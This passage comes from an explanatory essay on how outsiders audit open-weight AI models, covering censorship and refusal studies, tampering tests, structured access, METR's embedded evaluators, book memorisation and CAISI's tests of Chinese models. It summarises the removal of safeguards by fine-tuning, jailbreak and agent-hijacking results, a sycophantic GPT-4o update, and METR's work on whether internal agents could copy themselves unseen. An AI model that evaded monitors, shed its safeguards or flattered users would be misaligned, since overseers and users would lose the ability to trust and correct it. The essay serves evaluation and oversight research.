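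A refusal alone does not prove censorship. In the same study, OpenAI's moderation service, which labels text as harmful, flagged the Chinese topics more often than any other category, and violence was the most common reason. A model that declines to write political propaganda may likewise be avoiding either harm or politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates the two by comparing how often a model complies with requests about China-critical claims and with requests about benign ones. If the model is only avoiding harm, the subject of China should make little difference.

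For ten of the nineteen models tested, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China-critical claims than on the benign requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest fall, 78 points, from 96% of the benign requests to 18% of the China-critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the China-critical requests (83%) than the benign ones (70%), so its refusals of benign requests look like general caution about politics.

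How much the censorship matters depends on what people use the model for. A student of Chinese politics would run into it constantly, but an analyst who reads thousands of company reports might never notice it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to eight models from Chinese providers. Of 23,736 attempts, 18 (0.08%) ended in a lasting refusal. Fifteen of those came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

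In the finance study, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused no questions when the researchers reached it through an intermediary, but Moonshot's own service might still have filtered the same questions. A refusal rate therefore reflects both the model and the service used to reach it, and a query may not show which of them caused a refusal.

A downloaded model runs without the provider's filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's status, summarises work by Naseh and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek and Qwen models in the cloud and on local machines. They found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate its answers. This suggests that DeepSeek trained at least part of the censorship into R1.

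*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' internal activity to find what one represents and the other does not, which requires access to the weights. In a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3, the researchers found an internal feature that they associated with the Chinese government's positions. To test whether the feature affects the answers, they wrote 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and press freedom, and measured how closely the answers followed the official line. Thirty questions are enough to show that a feature has an effect, but too few to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it.

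Outsiders have fixed some of these faults themselves. *Refusal Steering* (2025) altered a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights so that it answered political questions it had previously refused. When asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the altered model gave a balanced answer, not an anti-Chinese one. Earlier, in February 2025, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Users of a closed model could not have made either change without the developer's help.

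This kind of repair is hard to verify because censored models don't always refuse to answer. *Refusal Steering* gives examples of Chinese models that changed the subject, left out facts or repeated the state's account. A test that counts phrases such as "I cannot answer" would miss the censorship in those replies, so the researchers used a second language model to judge them. The repair also exists only in the altered copies, so people who download the original or use DeepSeek's own service don't get it.

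### Tests for dangerous abilities

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, and its abilities were only a few months behind those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Auditors can count such refusals by querying a model, without access to its weights.

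Z.AI released its next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. It is unclear whether SaferAI's findings prompted the change. The change protects only against faults in later models, because copies of GLM-5.2 remain in circulation.

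Counting refusals is a poor measure of the worst an open model could do, because a user can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, a test that required the weights and the ability to retrain them. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability.

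OpenAI ran the test itself but let METR (2025), an outside non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, criticise the method. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one. METR had asked, for example, for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, so that readers could tell whether a model was refusing a task or was unable to do it. OpenAI published several graphs of a version trained only to stop refusing.

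In the unfinished recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, which OpenAI did not publish. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can attempt the fine-tuning again and check the scores, but they can't check the decision to release the model without knowing what score would have stopped it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues looked for comparable tests in the documents of other open models. They chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a model in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most popular 2025 model family. The table shows how many of the ten families had documents that mentioned each practice as a safety measure.

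| Practice | What the developer does | Families out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Keeps harmful material out of training | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Alters the model to see what a hostile user could get from it | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | Widens access in steps before publishing the weights | 0 |
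| Provenance | Gives others a way to recognise the model and trace its copies | 0 |

Casper and colleagues point out that developers may do these things without reporting them, so the zeros measure disclosure. Unreported tests still leave outsiders largely unable to tell whether anyone has tested a model after tampering.

In a broader review at the research institute RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice, which developed around closed models, misses the risks of publishing weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" standards to cover those risks, labelled PE1 to PE4, and checked 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

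Tse and colleagues want a developer to attack its own model by fine-tuning, editing and compressing it, and to give auditors full access to the weights. The developer should use the results to judge the release's marginal risk. It should also retest the affected parts whenever the training data, the model's design, its tools or the form of release changes materially, so a good result for one version would not carry over to the next.

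### Who does the looking

These reviews are evidence against the idea that publishing a model is enough to bring scrutiny. Examiners tend to choose models they already use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models named in scientific papers that used language models in 2026. Among papers that relied on a single model family, 44.0% used an open one, including 22.0% that used Alibaba's Qwen, 8.6% that used Meta's Llama and 0.8% that used Mistral. Few of these papers are likely to be audits, but people who work with a model every day have more chances to notice its faults, and Qwen has far more such users than Mistral.

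Cost further limits who can examine open models, because the largest ones need expensive hardware, and fine-tuning them takes still more computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues make this point about attackers, and conclude that the danger of misuse of leading open models comes mostly from groups with ample resources. The same reasoning applies to auditors, since a university group can thoroughly examine a model with eight billion weights but can least afford to test the models with the most dangerous abilities.

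Governments could make up some of the shortfall, but the voluntary US safety review apparently leaves out open models. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this exclusion in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Open models should still be compared with closed ones, which outsiders also test unevenly and with less access. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. If outsiders examine open models unevenly, that is a reason to pay more people to examine them. It counts against publishing a model only if the expected scrutiny was the reason for accepting a serious risk.

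### Reporting a fault

Software has established ways to report faults to people who can act on them. Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that general-purpose AI lacks these, and proposed three remedies. Researchers would file reports in a standard form, so that others can reproduce a fault and judge how serious it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of fault, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it affects, because a method that defeats one company's model often works on another's.

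The last proposal matters most for open models. The original developer may be only one of hundreds of organisations running the same weights. It usually has no list of the others, so a report sent only to the developer leaves them uninformed.

Outside researchers may still need a promise of legal protection to test a model that anyone can download. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open models don't consistently offer such protection, and some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

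McGregor and colleagues describe an experiment at a hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for faults in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for cash rewards. A panel that included OLMo's own safety staff judged their reports. It paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation, which describes what the model is for and where it fails. The weights stayed the same. Correcting the documentation is a modest repair, but it can reach people who already have a copy of the model, provided that they read the documentation.

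### Getting a repair to the people who need it

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault in a closed model, and get it fixed, without having the weights.

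Whether a fix to an open model spreads depends largely on who the fault harms. A bank whose credit model misjudges applicants risks legal trouble, and an analyst whose model refuses to discuss Moutai doesn't get an answer. Both have reason to install a fix, or to make their own if the developer is slow. When the fault is that a model helps with hacking, the harm falls on other people, and the users who would do that harm want to avoid the fix. The argument that downstream users can patch their own copies is therefore much stronger for bias, censorship and ordinary errors than for dangerous abilities, where it is weak.

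Developers sometimes publish a separate safety filter alongside an open model. The UK AI Security Institute considers these filters trivial to disable but still useful, because they prevent accidental harm, stop misuse by unsophisticated users and can be built into companies' products.

Many applications also share the same few base models. Tse and colleagues warn that an uncorrected bias or weakness in one of these can cause failures in many products at once. Sharing a base model also helps auditors, because one good audit of it is relevant to everything built on it, though how relevant depends on what people have changed since.

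### Altered copies and lost records

Open models often change a good deal after release. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that someone had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. A user of one of these copies can learn very little from an audit of the original about what the copy will refuse.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets can also weaken its safety training by accident. A hospital that adapts an audited model to its own records may end up with one that behaves less safely than the original. The hospital can repeat the audit on its own version, but it has to know that fine-tuning may have changed the result.

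Someone who finds an unfamiliar copy of a model would look first at its model card, where the developer describes what the model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 (75%) had safety fields and 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

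Many of the safety statements were too vague to check. Developers might warn on a card that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what they tested, what went wrong or under what kind of attack. Chae and colleagues also counted the safety-related terms on each card and found that download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation. Which developer made the model mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many such terms and Qwen few. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a short card can be more exact than a long one, but the result is still evidence against the hope that heavy use will force developers to document their models well.

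The most damaging gap in documentation is that developers have no standard way to disclose that they trained a model on text another model wrote, or on another model's judgments of which answers are better. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem. Faults can pass between models this way, as censorship did from DeepSeek-R1 to its distilled models. If a distilled model's card didn't mention R1, a user would have no reason to look up the audits of R1. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists the models that shaped a new one, the source of its safety training and how it behaved in tests.

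Technical methods can recover some of what the cards omit. Researchers can compare two models' weights to judge whether one was derived from the other, and developers can build a hidden watermark into a model to identify its copies. Casper and colleagues describe the limits of both. Current comparison methods would need millions of comparisons to map all the models on Hugging Face, and they don't handle models that users have made by merging several others. Watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, which are all common ways to modify an open model.

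## Can auditors get the same access without public release?

The white-box tests described so far require only the auditor to have the weights, and a developer can arrange that privately. Seger and colleagues base their main objection to the evaluation argument on this. They accept that outsiders catch faults that developers miss, and they expect open release to help most with complex problems, such as hidden abilities that appear only after someone fine-tunes the model. But they think structured access (deeper access for selected outsiders under agreed conditions) can provide much of the same benefit without releasing a dangerous model to the public.

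### Ways to test a model that stays private

A research API would let auditors do more than prompt a model. They could also request its activations at layer 20 for a thousand prompts, or fine-tune it on a file they supply and then prompt the fine-tuned version. These procedures would run on the developer's servers, so the weights would never leave them. An API that ran any procedure an auditor requested would provide de facto white-box access.

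In 2024, Casper and colleagues described designing an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once as an open research problem. One difficulty is that results that look harmless can reveal the model's weights. Inside a model, each weight multiplies a number that comes from an earlier part of the network. If the API returned both that number and the product, an auditor could divide the product by the number to get the weight, and could rebuild the model by repeating this many times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even the probabilities of possible next words can reveal details of a model's size and design.

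The developer therefore has to refuse some requests, and it can also cite security to refuse inconvenient ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling these disputes. They also describe a workaround in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, writes and debugs tests on those, and then submits the tests to run on the real model.

With a gated download, the developer sends the weights and training code to vetted people, who run the model on their own hardware. They can do any test that the public could do on an open model. They can also leak the weights, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers check who the recipients are, keep a record of them and put a unique fingerprint in each copy where possible.

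An auditor can instead work on the developer's machines in a secure room on its premises, examining everything without being able to take the model away. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, could allow similar access remotely. Charnock and colleagues report that current versions need all parties online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

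In a staged release, the developer offers a small version of the model through an API, watches what people do with it, fixes what it can and then offers a larger one. This shows how people use the model in practice, which a laboratory test can't. Seger and colleagues also treat staged release as a test of whether to publish the model at all. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publication would probably lead to misuse, because users of an open model could remove those safeguards.

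A bounty scheme pays members of the public who report new faults. When OpenAI tried one for ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 entries for a total of $20,000 in prizes. OpenAI said few went beyond what its own testers had noticed.

| Route | Queries | Fine-tuning | Gradients and internal activity | Keeping a copy for later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Yes | Sometimes, with limits | No | No |
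| Research API | Yes | Yes | As far as the API allows | No |
| Gated download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the developer's terms |
| Secure room or server | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staged release through an API | Yes | If the API offers it | No | No |
| Bounty | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Publication of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A private auditor can also get things that a download doesn't provide. Charnock and colleagues list training data, details of how the developer deploys the model, full reports of internal tests, and the thresholds that trigger safety filters. The developer can supply a version without safety training, so the auditor doesn't have to remove that training. And a private auditor can start before release, when a bad result may still change the decision to release, while outsiders who rely on a download have to wait until the model is public.

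Every outside auditor adds a place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, although the key gave access only to public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it, who refer to it by a codename. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because laboratories regularly recruit from one another. The risk of a leak is a reason to limit private access, but it can't be a reason to prefer publication, which gives everyone the weights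 from the start.

### What the laboratories have granted

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found no public record of an outside audit of a leading closed model that went beyond queries and limited documentation. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

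In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and try to provoke bad behaviour with prompts, but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. A poor score may then mean only that the evaluator ran out of time to get the model to do its best. If the evaluation runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and people will eventually use a version the evaluator didn't test.

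Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, covering 16 February to 16 March, in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could set up copies of themselves that ran without human knowledge. That depends on a company's security and monitoring as much as on the model, so published weights could have supplied only part of the answer.

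Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They count raw chains of thought as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text that the model produces. The pilot does not fully match any of the three levels. METR's summary of it mentions no access to weights, gradients or internal activity. The evaluators learned far more about the companies than an outsider could by downloading a model, but they may have had fewer ways to examine the models themselves.

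In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. According to METR, the employee found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then brought evaluators from METR into the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for the team. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions.

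The veto over publication ended only recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

Two publications from 5 November show what the deeper access produced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can therefore contradict it in public, at least on a matter of this size.

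The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of the arrangement. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where experts might disagree.

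### The developer sets the terms

Advocates of open models reply that access is weaker when it depends on a laboratory's permission than when outsiders have it by right. A laboratory that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, as Seger and colleagues themselves warn. It also has a motive to limit what even a good auditor sees, because a thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

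METR is unusually frank about such pressures. During the 2026 pilot, any company could leave without the public learning of it until it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor of open models has no such relationship to protect and can rank the models by name, as many of the studies of bias and censorship did.

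A developer can also influence an audit without interfering in it. Seger and colleagues use the phrase "independence by permissions" for research that is honest and well done, but whose subject is limited to what the developer allows. Outsiders also may not know what to ask for. Seger and colleagues cite a team that left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it couldn't tell whether the two shared the same base model. Publishing the weights would have let the team compare the models directly, although a short statement from OpenAI would also have told them whether the base model was the same.

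Money is another source of dependence. Donations fund METR, but it uses model access and computing credit that the companies provide. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less obviously independent than a charity. Anthropic says nobody has yet settled what evaluators inside a company should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

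Some of these problems can be fixed. Financial auditors in the United States also see confidential records, and the law requires them to register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Seger and colleagues suggest mandatory audits whose results go to the public or to a government overseer. They also suggest that a body with members from several sectors decide which researchers get access. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) propose that developers publish their criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access, which would at least make it harder for them to drop an auditor over an embarrassing finding.

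### People outside the chosen circle

Most researchers will never get to work from Anthropic's offices. OpenAI chooses its network of outside testers from applicants and decides which of them to use for each job. Some give as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Everyone else has to test closed models as an ordinary customer, under terms of service that may forbid what a tester needs to try.

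*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. The US Department of Justice gave software security researchers something similar in 2022, when it said it would stop prosecuting good-faith work under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't clearly cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers or encourages self-harm, because such tests don't involve breaking into anything.

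Developers were slow to protect outside evaluators. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection and that some policies actively discouraged them. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty schemes for other firms, launched a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's report on the launch names no AI developer that had adopted it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered the reporter's request for comment. Anthropic's own disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what they need to prove that a security flaw exists, and they may not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it restricts disclosure only to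 coordinate the timing.

Even a universal safe harbor would only make it safer to send queries. More people could do black-box audits, but deeper tests that require computing gradients or looking inside the model would still be limited to people the developer has chosen.

### If private access worked well

Suppose that someone other than the developer chose the auditors, and that the auditors had months to work, could run any test on the weights and could publish their findings. The need for deep access would then no longer be a reason to release a model publicly. Gradient searches, probes and fine-tuning work just as well in a secure facility, where the auditors could also read the training data and interview the people who built the model. For questions about a particular developer's conduct, this access would be better than downloading the weights.

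Public release would still bring in people no selection panel would think to invite, because a panel picks auditors for the faults it already suspects. A hospital technician adapting a model to local records, or a speaker of a minor language fine-tuning it for translation, may find a fault that nobody had commissioned a test for. A bounty reaches some of these people, but it only lets them query the model.

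Results would also remain easier to check with an open model, because anyone can rerun a test on the same file. In a private audit, the public has to trust the auditor. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell the rigorous evaluators from the friendly ones. Cotra concedes that there are limits to such publication. For example, METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

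Researchers also need models on which to develop auditing methods. *AuditBench*, for example, altered a Llama model without going through Meta. This is a good reason to have some capable open models, but a weak reason to release any particular new one, since an older model will often do. The reason is stronger when a new model has abilities or faults that older ones lack.

The remaining advantages of publication depend on the defects of today's private audits: short deadlines, no access to internals, redacted evidence, and auditors who need to stay on good terms with the company. These defects are a valid argument for openness, but they support better rules for auditors at least as well. Companies can also fix them quickly, as Anthropic showed when it gave up its veto. However, a company that grants access voluntarily can decline to renew it, whereas published weights stay available.

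Public release adds more outside evaluators for small models than for large ones. Thousands of people can examine a small model on their own machines, and no private scheme would admit that many. Few outsiders can afford to test the largest models, so a good private audit could include a large share of the people able to do it. The largest models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities, so the evaluation argument for publication is weakest for the models whose mistaken release would do the most harm.

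## What can a regulator learn from published weights?

A regulator, unlike an academic auditor, may be able to order a company to hand over records. But the regulator also has to prove that the company broke a rule, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls that part of the evidence.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of why this control matters. A vendor decides how easy its AI system is to inspect and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The regulator can impose a penalty only if it has evidence. In the model's solution, the vendor makes the system just inspectable enough to meet buyers' formal requirements, and its effort to prevent harm follows

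*e = (F ÷ k) × (H + Δ)*

up to the point where no harm remains. Here *e* is the effort, *F* the size of the penalty and *k* the cost of effort. *H* is the pressure from evidence that the vendor and its customer produce, and *Δ* is the pressure from independent audits. In a worked example, a system with no precautions has a 60% chance of causing harm. When customers can't easily switch vendors and nobody audits independently, the chance falls only to 37%. Easier switching brings it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

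Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in a real market. Publishing weights plausibly raises *Δ*, but only for harms that someone can detect by testing the model, and many of a regulator's questions are about other things.

| Question | Can tests on the weights answer it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Yes, though better methods may reveal more | Tests of the tools and products built on it |
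| Are its outputs biased? | Yes, for the model itself | Decisions made with the finished product |
| Has it memorised protected or private text? | Yes, if the regulator has the text to compare | None for the passages tested |
| How easily do its safeguards fail? | Yes | Tests of any filters a provider adds |
| Where did the training data come from? | Only in fragments | The developer's data records and contracts |
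| What tests did the developer run before release? | No | Internal reports and correspondence |
| Who uses the model, and for what? | No | Providers' logs, surveys, purchasing records |
| What harm has followed? | No | Incident reports, complaints, court files |

### Books inside the weights

Copyright disputes depend on two of these questions: what a model has memorised and where its training data came from. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much 14 open models had memorised from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The team picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

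A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.5%, so the model would reproduce the passage about once in 194 tries. At 0.8, it would do so about once in 70,000 tries. Because the product shrinks so fast, it is very unlikely to be high for a long, distinctive passage unless the model has memorised the passage. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

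An auditor with the weights can run the passage through the model once and read off all 50 probabilities. An auditor whose API returns only text has to prompt the model repeatedly and count successes. At the 0.1% threshold, that takes about 1,000 prompts for each expected success. The study divided *The Great Gatsby* into about 27,000 overlapping passages, so checking this short novel would take about 27 million prompts. An API could avoid this by returning the probability of every token in a text the auditor supplies, but developers may limit such access for security reasons.

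Cooper and colleagues also checked their method for false positives. They ran it on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In the book they report in most detail, it found only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. They then tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended, and no passage reached the threshold apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

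Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two books consists of passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
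|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, starting from only the first few words of its first chapter. Their main intervention was to insert the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

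Average memorisation rates can hide books that a model has memorised almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A regulator who saw only the average might conclude that memorisation was rare and miss a case that would rightly concern Orwell's publisher.

The method also gives some evidence about undisclosed training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had not said whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues concluded from the memorised text that one model from each company had been trained on at least parts of some books in that dataset. Models do not memorise everything they are trained on, so a failure to extract a book doesn't show that the developer never used it. A regulator also can't tell from the weights whether the developer bought the book, licensed it or downloaded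 a pirated copy.

### Memorisation in court

Memorisation matters legally because a model that contains a book may count as a copy of it. If so, each download of an open model could count as distributing another copy. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court can order infringing copies destroyed. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but warn that it may do so. Publishing weights therefore gives plaintiffs better evidence and may increase the developer's liability, which gives developers a reason not to publish.

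When Cooper and colleagues wrote, American courts had not accepted the argument that a model is an infringing version of its training books, and Meta won the suit that Kadrey had joined. The study helps plaintiffs by undermining the claim that models store only general patterns. But it also helps defendants by making class actions harder, because memorisation varies so much between books that evidence for one author's claim does little to support another's.

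Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. A Munich court held, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The Munich case concerned a closed model, which shows that heavy memorisation can be proved from outputs alone. Weights are more useful for measuring how much a model has memorised, or for testing a claim that it has memorised nothing.

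### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It tests AI models and helps write voluntary standards, but does not regulate companies. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

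In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The security gaps were larger. CAISI tested whether agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks, would follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for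 the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from locally hosted weights. CAISI's later reports covered other Chinese open models. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

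In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on processors it had rented. DeepSeek's published scores put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. One of the tests behind this result was PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is not public, so developers could not have trained on its questions. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it is less likely to have picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad.

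CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described an illegal hacking purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on a known software flaw step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

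#### Did CAISI need the weights?

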